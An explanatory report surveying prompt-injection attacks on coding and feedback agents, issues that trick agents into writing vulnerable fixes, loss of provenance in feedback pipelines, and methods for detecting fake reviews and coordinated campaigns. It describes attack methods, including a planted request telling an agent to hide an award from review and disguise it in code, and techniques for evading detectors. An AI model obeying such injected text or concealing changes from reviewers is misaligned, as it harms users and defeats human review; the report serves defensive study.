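| Real GitHub attacks, replayed | GPT-5.6 Luna | The model took the attacker's action in its first response | 19% |
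| The same attacks, replayed | Three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 0% |

Part of the difference comes from the age of the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* tested four models on 35 injected commands each. An earlier Claude model failed to resist 11 of them, and a later one failed to resist four. For OpenAI's models, the number fell from five to one. The models in the GitHub replay are newer than those that Singh and colleagues tested, so attacks on them should succeed less often.

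Newer models don't resist attacks better on every task, though. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), by Fukang Zhu, Binbin Zhao and colleagues, tested commands that an attacker had planted in a repository's files. When the task was to run the project's tests, 51.3% of the attacks succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4, compared with 45% with GPT-5.5. When the task was to fix a bug, 5% succeeded with GPT-5.4 and 15% with GPT-5.5. Each figure seems to rest on only about 40 runs, so the second difference is about four attacks.

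The more important result is the gap between the tasks, from 51.3% to 5% with the same agent and model. An agent running tests normally executes what it finds in a test file, so a command there looks like part of the job. Across the whole study, the type of task made a 4.5-fold difference, according to another post by Vaughan (2026).

The rate for bug fixing in *Beyond the Payload* is probably lower than the 66.5% that Singh and colleagues found because the command was in a different place. Agents in both experiments were fixing issues, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment the command was usually in the issue itself or in material that came with it, and the agent had been told to carry out the issue. In *Beyond the Payload*, the command was in a file that the agent came across while working. If this is right, feedback agents that write code are closer to the higher figure, because the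 user's report is their assignment.

The two studies also differ on how much the software around the model matters. Singh and colleagues found no difference between agents that used the same model. In *Beyond the Payload*, 51.3% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded when it ran in Codex, but only 11.8% succeeded when it ran in another agent, OpenCode. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will be equally safe in every product.

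The attacks also differed in quality. Tenet copied the look of Sentry's advice, and Singh and colleagues fitted their malicious requests to real issues. Many of the attacks from GitHub were cruder, and 34 of the 43 didn't name any of the target's tools or output fields. A serious attacker could test a command on a copy of the target's setup, as Khan did with Cline, and reword it until it worked. This is easiest when the agent's configuration is public, as it often is in open-source projects.

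The rates in the replay were also low because it stopped after one response. An agent usually takes many steps, and it might read a file or list a directory before it does what the attacker wants. The replay captured only the first step of such an attack. It also used simplified directions in place of each project's own, and the real directions might have made the agent safer or more vulnerable.

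The definitions of success differ too. In the replay, a model failed as soon as it tried to use a tool the way the attacker wanted, even though the tool was an imitation. In the tests on live workflows, the attack also had to get past the real system's other barriers. If a model obeyed a command to send out a key, it would fail the replay, but the attack on a live workflow would not succeed if there was no key to find.

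The fact that those four models obeyed none of the attacks in the replay also doesn't mean they are immune. Eleven of the 43 attacks were copies of the same bait, so the researchers tested at most 33 different texts. A model that obeyed 5% of such attacks would have an 18% chance of obeying none of 33. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who posted 20 different reports would have a 64% chance of getting the agent to obey at least one.

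## Can an ordinary-looking request do harm without any hidden instruction?

Kings_Herald is a small game bot for the chat service Discord. When players ask for a new feature, the bot files the request as a GitHub issue, and the owner has a coding agent build it. On 10 September 2026, one of these issues asked for a new command that would give the player who requested it a million points whenever anybody used it. The issue included instructions for the agent to keep the award secret during review and to disguise it in the code if necessary.

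Nakibly and Babo found the request in their census of hidden text on GitHub because the part about the points was in an HTML comment. The census covers only what people post, so it doesn't show whether the agent carried out the request. None of the five models in the replay carried it out, but the replay recorded only a single response, and building a command usually takes more than one.

The player could also have asked for the points openly. Without the demand for secrecy, rewarding whoever suggests a command sounds like something a game might well do.

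This differs from the attacks on triage agents, in which an instruction makes the agent do something outside its job, such as sending out access keys while it labels an issue. In principle, an agent can avoid those attacks by treating the report as data and taking instructions only from its operator. But here the operator's instruction is to build what players ask for, so an agent that obeyed only its operator would still build the requested command. Even with data and instructions separated, somebody has to decide which requests to accept. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking malicious text is only part of the problem, and that designers should also ask "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised". In Kings_Herald's case, any player can ask for a change to the game's code and have an agent write it.

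### Correct fixes that contain a vulnerability

A million points in a small game does little harm, but similar requests can put security holes into serious software. In *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on coding agents that fix bugs. To real bug reports, they added suggestions that sounded like a helpful developer's, such as recording more details for debugging, but that would create a security weakness if followed.

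The attacker in this study can write text in an issue but can't see how the agent works, and gets only one attempt. An attack succeeds if the agent's code fixes the reported bug, passes all the project's tests, and contains the weakness the attacker intended. Such tests mostly check whether the software works, not whether someone could abuse it.

Peng and colleagues combined three agents (Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands) with four models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2). The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Success rates across the 12 combinations depended heavily on the weakness:

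| Weakness the suggestion would create | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes secrets where others can read them | 15.0% | 56.3% |
| A web page runs an attacker's script | 0% | 27.4% |
| The program runs a user's input as code | 0% | 13.8% |
| An attacker can alter a database query | 0% | 2.8% |

The first attack probably worked best because programmers add logging all the time. For example, an agent repairing a login page might also add code that records every user's password in a log file. Without any added suggestion, at most 6% of the fixes contained one of the four weaknesses.

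The paper also gives overall success rates of 18.1% to 62.9%. These seem to count a bug as a success if any of the four suggestions worked on it, so they overstate what an attacker could achieve with a single report.

In a separate test with Kimi-K2, a general instruction to avoid risky patterns and keep things secure helped only a little, lowering the success rate of attacks that expose secrets from 54.2% to 43.3%. The researchers also gave the model the malicious report and a record of harmless steps from an earlier run without the attack, then let it write only the final fix. The attack still worked 47.5% of the time, so an operator who watched only the agent's steps before the fix might see nothing wrong.

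Fixes that took the agent fewer steps were more likely to contain a weakness. This matters for systems like Brex's, which look for small jobs, although Brex also limits its agents to low-risk frontend changes.

The study covers only four types of weakness and leaves out bugs that an agent couldn't fix even when it wasn't under attack. Qwen3-Coder, one of the language models tested, also classified each fix as vulnerable or not.

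A weakness in code does no harm if the program never runs that code. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only vulnerable code that other parts of the program call. Their method added false evidence, such as invented error messages and requirements, to real bug reports and revised the text up to ten times in response to the agent's patches. The resulting vulnerable code ran only when somebody entered particular text, so the project's tests never reached it.

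Depending on the agent and the model, 71% to 91% of the patches that fixed the bug also contained a vulnerability by this standard. The researchers exploited 10% to 73% of the correct patches. The share that can be exploited may be higher because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

Peng and colleagues' method scored 20% or less in this test because the program usually didn't call the vulnerable code. But the main comparison used a weakness that lets an attacker run system commands, which wasn't among the four in the earlier study, so the comparison doesn't refute the result on exposed secrets.

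Later work, partly on newer models, also found high success rates. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 750 malicious issues based on 150 real bugs and gave them to an agent running GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-R. Between 48.5% and 54.0% of the attempts produced a fix that passed the tests but contained the vulnerability. The researchers didn't adapt the issues to each model, but they had kept only those that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the vulnerability. A real attacker could select issues the same way.

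The attack was tested against Claude Opus 4.5 only on the 206 issues where it had already succeeded against all three of the other models, and it succeeded on 85.4% of them. Because the issues were selected this way, the test can't show that better models are easier to fool, as Trad and colleagues suggest they may be because they follow instructions better. Even if the attack had failed on the other 544 issues, it would have succeeded against Opus on 23% of the full set.

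In the same study, language models looked for attacks by reading the issue, the patch and the results of automated security scans together. In 359 of 600 missed attacks, the model had mistaken the malicious part for an ordinary bug fix or feature request.

None of these studies included attacks on the Claude 5.5 or GPT-5.6 models that Nakibly and Babo tested. Those models may do better, but resisting a command unrelated to the task is different from rejecting bad advice about how to do the task. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of software built by giving an agent plain-language instructions, found that agents sometimes recognised a risk and wrote the insecure code anyway. Detailed, professional-sounding instructions could make them follow an insecure specification too literally.

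One accepted weakness can also lead to others. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents carry vulnerabilities from existing code into new code. In its tests, the existing code came from neighbouring applications that the new code didn't depend on.

### How a stranger's wish becomes an internal ticket

It is easier to question a request if you know that a stranger made it. A feedback agent can lose this information on the way from the complaint to the code. Suppose someone called Mira gives the photo-sharing app two stars and writes: "Why do I need a code every time I open this on my tablet? It's MY tablet. Please just stop asking." In a badly designed system, her review might go through the eight stages like this:

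| Stage | What happens | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The agent saves the text, rating, date, store and Mira's user name | Nothing |
| Filter | The review stays in because it is specific | Nothing |
| Classify | The agent labels it "feature request: login" and removes the name to protect her privacy | The author |
| Group | The agent merges it with 40 other complaints about login codes, some of them only about codes that arrive late | Her wording, including the tablet |
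| Rank | The group, which mixes app reviews and forum posts, gets one priority score | The channel |
| Write the ticket | "Remove repeated login codes" appears in the tracker under the agent's name | The fact that this was a user's wish |
| Change the code | A coding agent treats the ticket as an assignment from the company and removes the check | |
| Review | The reviewer sees a change that matches an internal ticket | |

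Mira only wanted the app to remember her tablet, but the change would remove the codes for every user. The ticket would look the same if she had invented the problem.

Real systems differ in how much of the original feedback they keep. Brex's tickets at least link back to the evidence. Notion, the workplace app company, offers a feedback agent template called *All Feedback Router* and uses it for more than 200 items a week. Its instructions are to extract the core issue, the environment, signs of urgency, and relevant links or screenshots, and then create a ticket. They don't include recording the author or keeping the original wording. A reader might be able to find both, but only by following a link.

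*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this provenance loss. If the rewritten text also appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants, as when a reviewer's preference starts to look like company policy, the survey calls it "safety attribute laundering". Filtering out injected commands doesn't prevent this. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent rewrites an outsider's text as its own memory, the text can gain authority even if it no longer contains any explicit command.

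Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of losing a warning that a claim is unverified. Three language models had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as turning off the second login step for an account that runs a nightly job. Each action came with a note claiming that it was authorised, and the claim was marked as unverified. With the mark in place, the models approved at most 5% of the actions on average. After one model summarised the note and another shortened it for storage, the approval rate rose to between 57% and 81%. The experiment involved no attacker; the models that summarised and shortened the note often dropped the warning.

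A better summariser preserved the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but two of the models still approved 43% and 48% of the actions. In some summaries, the warning came in a separate sentence after a confident statement that the action was authorised. One model's approval rate was 16% when the claim was labelled unverified and 87% when it was labelled only as reported by the requester. A ticket marked only "requested by a user" may therefore do little to make a coding agent cautious.

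Hu tested mostly small open models, and used claims about authorisation rather than users' complaints, so the numbers probably don't apply directly to complaints. Hu recommends storing a claim's status as structured data attached to the claim, where no summary can reword it, but doesn't build a system that does this. For Mira's review, this could be a field containing "Google Play, unverified user, no employee has approved this" that stays with the request until somebody merges the code.

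### Requests that honest users also make

Knowing who wrote a request wouldn't be enough to rule out harm, because honest users often ask for weaker security. They want to stay signed in, skip the login code, or open a shared album without an account. Some want an app to read all their files so they don't have to select them one by one. Developers ask for more detailed error logs, the kind of request that worked best for Peng and colleagues.

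Each of these requests carries a risk that the person asking may not see. If an app can read every file, for instance, a single flaw in it may expose them all. An attacker can copy an honest request word for word, so the text may contain no clue to the motive. Peng and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer could paste the same bad advice from a tutorial, and that the agent couldn't tell the developer from an attacker.

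Sometimes the company should grant the request. Remembering Mira's tablet for 30 days would solve her problem while adding a modest risk, and many companies would consider that worthwhile. Whether Mira is sincere matters less than how much risk the change adds and whether the company wants to accept it.

### Judging the effect or the source

One approach is to judge a request only by what the change would do, regardless of who made it. Removing a login check makes every account less secure, whether an attacker, a customer or the head of product suggested it. This approach still works when the request no longer includes its author's name, and an attacker gains nothing by using older or more respectable accounts.

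*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an approver that judges each command a coding agent runs by its consequences, while the system can still undo them. The approver is meant to block anything that goes beyond the user's task. But the design assumes that the user's request is benign, so if the task is to remove the login code, removing it counts as correct behavior.

Effects can also be hard to see or judge. Code that runs only after a particular input may look harmless in every test. Judging an effect sometimes requires knowing its source. In a game, a rule that gives a player a million points is fine if the owner is awarding a prize, but not if the player secretly wrote it.

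The other approach is to limit what a request can lead to based on its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a rule like this for agents that store what they read. The system labels each piece of text by the channel it arrived through, never by its content. Text from an untrusted channel can't justify a consequential action unless several independent trusted parties support it or the user newly approves that particular action. Clever wording doesn't get around this rule because the label doesn't depend on content, and many fake accounts don't either because none of them is trusted.

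A feedback agent often exists to act on what strangers write, but under this rule an accurate warning from an unknown security researcher would have to wait for approval like everything else. Trusted people also make bad requests or pass on bad requests from strangers.

Nakibly and Babo would remove hidden text only if outsiders wrote it, but it can be easy to mistake who wrote it. In the Kings_Herald case, the project's own bot filed the player's request, so a filter that checked only which account posted the issue might have left the hidden text in.

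Combining the two approaches avoids some of these problems. A company could let anyone's complaint lead to a corrected tooltip, but require a named employee to decide on any change to logins, permissions or payments. Mira's request would wait for that decision, ideally with her original review attached, and the agent wouldn't need to guess her motives. However, the rule would cover only the dangers the company has thought of, which would include the login codes but probably not a new command in a game.

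## Can a single fake report be recognised?

A false complaint may describe an ordinary bug that doesn't exist, in ordinary words and without asking for anything dangerous. An operator who wants to catch it has two kinds of signal. One is the text, including its vocabulary, length and resemblance to other reports. The other is the author's behaviour, such as the age of the account, how much it posts in a day, how often its ratings differ from everyone else's, and whether its owner ever bought the product.

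Most research on these signals uses reviews of hotels, restaurants and shop products. Behaviour has usually been the better signal, but the operator of a feedback agent often can't see much of it. When fakes are rare, even a good detector flags more genuine reports than fake ones.

### Copied reviews and paid reviews

*Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008) was the first serious attempt to detect opinion spam. It separates untruthful reviews from those that discuss only the brand and from texts that aren't reviews, such as adverts. Its definition of untruthful reviews includes those meant to mislead "opinion mining systems" as well as human readers, so it also covers fake feedback aimed at an AI agent.

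A program could easily find adverts and similar content, but untruthful reviews were much harder to detect. Jindal and Liu read a large number of reviews and couldn't reliably tell which were untruthful, so they used copying as a stand-in for untruthfulness. They treated two reviews as duplicates if they shared at least 90% of their word pairs. They ignored repeats by one account on one product, because the reviewer might have clicked submit twice. Among 5.8 million Amazon reviews, they found 55,319 suspicious duplicates, of which 50,869 came from accounts that had posted the same text about different products.

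They then trained a program on 4,488 of these duplicates and 218,514 other reviews, all of manufactured goods such as electronics. Given one duplicate and one other review, the program scored the duplicate as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it used only the text of the reviews, the figure fell to 63%.

Duplicated text is poor evidence that a report is fake, though. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) points out that a duplicated review isn't necessarily deceptive. Honest duplicates are even more likely among bug reports, because two people with the same crash may paste in the same error message, and one person may post the same report on GitHub and in an app store. A rule that deletes all matching reports would also help someone block a fix, since they could repost a genuine report from other accounts to get the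 original deleted.

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) avoided the problem by commissioning fake reviews. They paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to imagine they worked in the marketing department of one of 20 Chicago hotels and write a positive review of it. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out first-time reviewers because their reviews were more likely to be fake.

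Three students each judged 160 of the reviews and were right 53% to 62% of the time. They were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. The best program was right 89.8% of the time on hotels it hadn't seen in training. It relied on word pairs and counts of words in categories such as emotion or leisure. Genuine reviews had more concrete words, such as "bathroom", "small" and "floor", while fake ones had more words about the writer's trip, such as "husband" and "vacation".

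### Why the same method did worse on Yelp

The review site Yelp filters out reviews it suspects are fake and, unusually, has let the public read them. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, collected reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, about 14% of which Yelp had filtered. They repeated Ott and colleagues' method with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, and it was right 88.8% of the time on the paid reviews but only 67.6% on Yelp's hotel reviews. When they trained the program on the paid fakes and tested it on Yelp's reviews, it was right 53% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

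Much of this gap comes from where each team got its labels. Ott and colleagues knew which reviews were fake because they had paid people to write them. But the fake and genuine reviews came from different people on different websites, so the program could score well by recognising the crowd workers' writing. Mukherjee and colleagues compared word frequencies on a scale where 0 means identical. The paid fakes differed from the genuine reviews by 0.27, while Yelp's filtered hotel reviews differed from the unfiltered ones by only 0.12. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that people paid $1 knew little about the hotels and didn't try very hard, whereas someone who fakes a review on Yelp knows the business and has something to gain.

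Yelp's labels have a different weakness. The study counted a review as fake if Yelp's filter had caught it, and some of those reviews were probably genuine. Mislabelled reviews lower any program's score, so 67.6% may slightly understate how well text methods work.

The labels also make the study's best-known result harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues described each reviewer by five measures: the most reviews posted in one day, the share of positive ratings, the average review length, the deviation from other people's ratings, and the similarity between the reviewer's own texts. A program using only these measures was about 83% accurate, and adding word pairs raised its accuracy to about 85% or 86%. Three quarters of the suspected reviewers had posted at least six reviews in a single day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. However, the researchers suspect that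 Yelp's filter also relies on behaviour. If it does, their program partly learned to imitate the filter, and its accuracy is weaker evidence that behaviour reveals fakes.

Other research on lying in text has similar problems. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are false. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify. About a quarter used Ott and colleagues' collections, which Loconte and colleagues warn may inflate accuracy for the reason given above. Programs tested on a different dataset lost 4.7 percentage points on average. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, probably because most researchers had prompted them without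 training them for the task.

### Comparing a reviewer with the majority

One behavioural method needs no text at all. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation*, look for people whose ratings disagree with the majority too often to be chance. On a five-star scale, the method works like this:

1. Give every reviewer a weight of 1.
2. Calculate each product's average rating, with each rating counted according to its author's weight.
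3. Mark a rating as disagreeing if it falls on the other side of the midpoint from the average. Three stars or more counts as good, so a one-star rating disagrees with an average of 4.2.
4. Set each reviewer's new weight to 1 minus the share of their ratings that disagree. Someone who disagrees on six products out of ten drops to 0.4.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle, or at most ten times. This limits how far fake ratings can drag the average and make honest reviewers look like the odd ones out.
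6. Calculate how likely each reviewer's record would be by chance.

The last step uses the binomial distribution. If a share φ of all ratings disagree with the majority, the chance that a reviewer with n ratings disagrees at least k times is:

**P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × φⁱ × (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i ratings out of n. If 10% of all ratings disagree, the chance that a reviewer disagrees on at least six products out of ten is about 1 in 6,800. Savage and colleagues tested 1.86 million Amazon reviewers. If all of them had ten ratings, about 270 would disagree that often by chance. They therefore required a probability below 0.05 divided by the number of reviewers, or about 1 in 37 million. At that threshold, at least nine of the ten ratings would have to disagree.

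The method picked out 187 reviewers. Savage and colleagues examined the 20 with the highest share of disagreeing ratings. They judged at least 17 very likely to be spammers based on other signs, such as repeated text or many reviews on one day, but had no way to confirm this.

A method this strict flags few people, but it can't catch someone who uses each account only once. In the example, a reviewer with seven or fewer ratings could never reach the threshold, even if all of them disagreed. In Jindal and Liu's data, 68% of Amazon reviewers had written only one review.

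The method also assumes that most reviewers are honest and that honest people broadly agree. The second assumption is doubtful for bugs. If a bug affects only one phone model, its owners will disagree with everyone else, and so will the first person to notice any new bug. Some of the reviewers the method flagged also seemed to mean what they wrote. One had attacked several albums by each of three female pop artists, apparently out of dislike for the style. Savage and colleagues call this "agenda spam" and still count it as spam. A software company might not want to count it that way, because a user who hates every redesign and says so is giving real feedback.

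### Reviews written by language models

Language models have removed some of the older clues, because an attacker can use them to write as many different versions of a complaint as they want. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, people flagged 35.8% of the machine-written reviews as fake, but they also flagged 34.2% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The seven language models in the same test, all in the top ten of a public leaderboard in March 2025, detected about 9% of the fakes on average. One classified all 50 reviews as real, though newer models may do better.

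*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which training raised people's accuracy at recognising machine-written text only to about 55%. In another experiment it cites, however, people who used language models for writing every day recognised machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage for people who knew the models well, perhaps because a review is only a few sentences long.

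Specialised detectors can score very well on the kind of text they were trained on. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained one on machine-written Google reviews and reached an F1 score of 99.98%, but it performed worse on an outside collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Detectors also have trouble with text from new models. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect training examples from all of them.

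Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much such changes matter. They set nine detectors to flag 1% of ordinary human texts by mistake, then altered the texts. For eight of the nine, the choice of model that had written the text mattered more than any alteration. Two of the best detectors reacted as follows:

| Change to the machine-written text | Detector | Share caught before | Share caught after |
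|---|---|---|---|
| Another program paraphrases it | Binoculars | 74% | 68% |
| Synonyms replace about a fifth of the words | Binoculars | 74% | 30% |
| Only the first 50 words or so remain | Fast-DetectGPT | 72% | 32% |

The paraphrasing program in this test is old, and Shill and Nandi cite newer ones, built to avoid detection, that work much better. The result for short texts is probably the most important for feedback agents, because Amazon reviews average about 30 words and half of the App Store reviews in Martens and Maalej's sample had 63 characters or fewer. A third detector, RADAR, seemed to improve on 50-word texts because it caught 74% of the machine-written ones, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of those written by people.

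Invisible characters had an even larger effect on human-written texts. When the researchers inserted them, one detector wrongly flagged 98% of the texts. Removing the characters brought this back to about 1%, so operators should remove them before running a detector.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't show which reports are false. A user may ask a chatbot to translate a bug report or correct its grammar, and an attacker can write lies by hand. Shill and Nandi cite a study in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers. A company that discarded every report such a detector flagged could lose much of the feedback from users who aren't native English speakers.

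Traces of machine-written reviews are easier to find in bulk than in a single review. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, which marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a real transaction or experience. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became slightly more negative than verified ones. Most of the effect came from new models rather than price cuts. Lerman and colleagues think companies were attacking their competitors, which is plausible but not certain, since Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism. The study doesn't identify which reviews were fake, and a feedback agent has to decide about each one.

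### When most reports are genuine

Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine reports (its false positive rate). It flags 585 reports, 90 fake and 495 genuine, so only about 15% of the flagged reports are fake.

The detector looks much better when fakes are more common:

| Share of reports that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
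|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

In general, with a base rate b, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is:

**Precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))**

If 100 of 10,000 reports are fake, then for nine out of ten flags to be right, a detector can wrongly flag only about ten of the 9,900 genuine reports, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Martens and Maalej reported results in this range for their app store classifier, though its scores may be too high. Shill and Nandi tested detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, Binoculars would flag 74 of 100 machine-written texts and 99 of 9,900 human ones.

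Many published accuracy figures come from tests in which half the examples are fake, so they match the bottom row of the table. When Mukherjee and colleagues kept Yelp's natural mix, in which 14% of reviews were filtered, the F1 score of their text classifier fell from about 70% to 32%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that if 90% of statements belong to one class, the average program is right 83.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right 90% of the time.

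An operator can't easily find out which row applies. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and Yelp had filtered about 14% of those in the Chicago sample. Like Apple's figures, these leave out the fakes that the filters missed, which are the only fakes the operator of a feedback agent sees. Fakes are probably rarer and harder to recognise after filtering, and both changes make a second detector less reliable.

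### What the platform can see

The platform that hosts reviews has far more data for judging them than a company that only reads them. In Jindal and Liu's data, an Amazon review had eight public items: the product, the reviewer's ID, the rating, the date, the title, the text, and two counts of readers' votes on whether it was helpful. Mukherjee and colleagues list other data that Yelp could draw from its own records, including network addresses, locations, session logs, clicks and mouse movements. Trustpilot says its systems analyse hundreds of data points and find about 82% of the fakes it removes.

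| Signal | Platform | Company reading public posts | Company with its own logged-in form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The author's other posts | Yes | Often, if the profile is public | Only those sent to the company |
| Device | Yes | Rarely, though Google Play tells developers the phone model | Yes |
| Network address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment | If the sale went through the platform | No | Yes, for paying customers |
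| Posts the filter has removed | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

A company that reads only public posts therefore depends mostly on the text, the weaker of the two signals. It can still check public profile details such as the account's age, but this won't stop a patient attacker. Few of the accounts behind the hidden attacks on GitHub were new.

A company's own form gives it much better data, including whether the author is a customer. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification because neither people nor models can tell from the text whether a review is fake. But verification proves only that someone bought the product. The Amazon reviewers whom He and colleagues observed, who bought products and were then refunded, would have passed that check.

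### What discarding a genuine report costs

Savage and colleagues argue that wrongly accusing an honest reviewer does more harm than missing a spammer, because it offends people and can cause a public backlash. A feedback agent that silently drops an honest report avoids the backlash but makes the mistake harder to notice. The user assumes the company knows about the bug, and the company never learns it lost the report.

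To decide whether to discard flagged reports, the company can compare the harm from each kind of error. In the example with 1% fakes, discarding everything the detector flags removes 90 fakes and 495 genuine reports, which is worth doing only if letting one fake through does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing one genuine report. With 10% fakes, it is worth doing if letting a fake through does more than half as much harm as losing a genuine report. A fake that leads to a weaker login check could easily do that much harm, but most fakes would probably just waste some of the agent's time.

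The loss also depends on how many people report the same thing. The upload bug in the photo app had 120 reports and a score of 240. Losing 5% of those reports would lower its score to 228, which would hardly matter. The attacker would lose 90% of their fakes and need about 770 accounts instead of 81 to get the false complaint to the top. A detector with many false positives can therefore still protect a ranking that counts accounts, at least until the attacker learns to evade it.

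But the errors may not be spread evenly. If the upload bug mostly affected people who write English as a second language, a text detector might remove most of their reports.

Jindal and Liu suggested giving a suspicious review less weight without deciding whether it is spam. If 15% of flagged reports are fake, a flagged report has an 85% chance of being genuine and should count for about 0.85 of a normal one. If 10% of all reports are fake, a flagged report should count for only about a third of a normal one.

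Giving suspicious reports less weight doesn't help when only one person has noticed a serious flaw. A security researcher who writes to a company for the first time may have a new account, no purchase record and a complaint that nobody else has made, and may have used a chatbot to polish the English. Each of these would lead some detector to flag the report, and if the company discards it, the company may not hear about the flaw again until somebody exploits it.

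## Can a coordinated campaign be told apart from real anger?

Comparing accounts can expose a campaign even when every report in it looks ordinary. For example, 81 complaints that login codes lock people out of their photos may each look genuine, but an operator has good reason to doubt them if the accounts behind them have also all reviewed the same three obscure apps. But users also post similar complaints at the same time when an update breaks something or when they organise a protest, so coordination doesn't prove that anyone is lying.

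### Linking accounts

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains the usual method, which starts with a network that connects each account to the things it did, such as posting a sentence, sharing a link or reviewing an app. A program links two accounts if they did the same thing, often only if they did it within a minute or a day of each other. Rare coincidences should count for more. Millions of people review the same messaging app, but if only three people have ever reviewed a certain torch app, they may well be connected. The program then looks for groups of accounts that have an unusual number of actions in common.

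Suppose five accounts, A to E, complain about the photo app's login codes on the same day. Their profiles show what else they have reviewed:

| App | Accounts that reviewed it | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-sharing app | 10,000 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Messaging app | 1,000,000 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Torch app | 3 | A, B, C |
| Horoscope app | 3 | A, B, C |
| Puzzle game | 3 | A, B, C |

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, proposed a way to score such groups. A group S contains accounts and the targets they reviewed, and each review is a link between the two:

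**g(S) = total weight of the links inside S ÷ number of accounts and targets in S**

A link to a target with d reviewers weighs 1 ÷ log(d + 5), using the natural logarithm. A review of the torch app therefore weighs 0.48, one of the photo app 0.11, and one of the messaging app 0.07. The weights change which group looks most suspicious:

| Group | Score if every link weighs 1 | Score with FRAUDAR's weights |
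|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and the three small apps | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| A, B, C and all five apps | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| All five accounts and all five apps | 1.90 | 0.52 |

Without the weights, D and E would fall under suspicion for using two popular apps. With them, A, B and C stand out.

FRAUDAR starts with every account and target in the data and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the remaining group with the highest score. When nothing remains, it returns the highest-scoring group it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group always scores at least half as much as the highest-scoring group in the data.

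The attacker could make A, B and C look more normal by having each review 50 popular apps, a tactic Hooi and colleagues call camouflage. This doesn't lower the group's score, because the new links lead outside the group and a link's weight depends only on how many reviews the app has. Camouflage can still make it harder to separate the fake accounts from honest ones. *BadLink* (2018) simulated attacks in which each fake account posted 15 fake reviews and some random camouflage, and FRAUDAR had a precision of 82%. The paper's own method, which also considers how likely each product is to get a review, caught every fake account and wrongly flagged one honest user. When each account posted only five fake reviews, all the methods struggled.

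### How much fraud can stay hidden

FRAUDAR's guarantee also limits how much an attacker can get past it. If the attacker uses m accounts on n targets, the number of fake reviews that can escape detection is at most:

**2 × (m + n) × g × log(m/λ + 5)**

Here g is the score of the group FRAUDAR returned, and λ is the smallest share of fakes among any target's reviews. No group can score more than 2g, so the reviews in the attacker's group weigh at most 2g × (m + n) in total. Each target has at most m fake reviews, one per account, and so at most m/λ reviews in all. Each fake review therefore weighs at least 1 ÷ log(m/λ + 5), and dividing the maximum total weight by this minimum gives the limit.

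Hooi and colleagues calculated how many fake reviews an attacker could add to a set of TripAdvisor reviews and be sure of staying hidden, assuming that at least half of each target's reviews were fake. An attacker with 50 accounts and 100 targets would have to post fewer than 100 fake reviews, an average of less than two per account.

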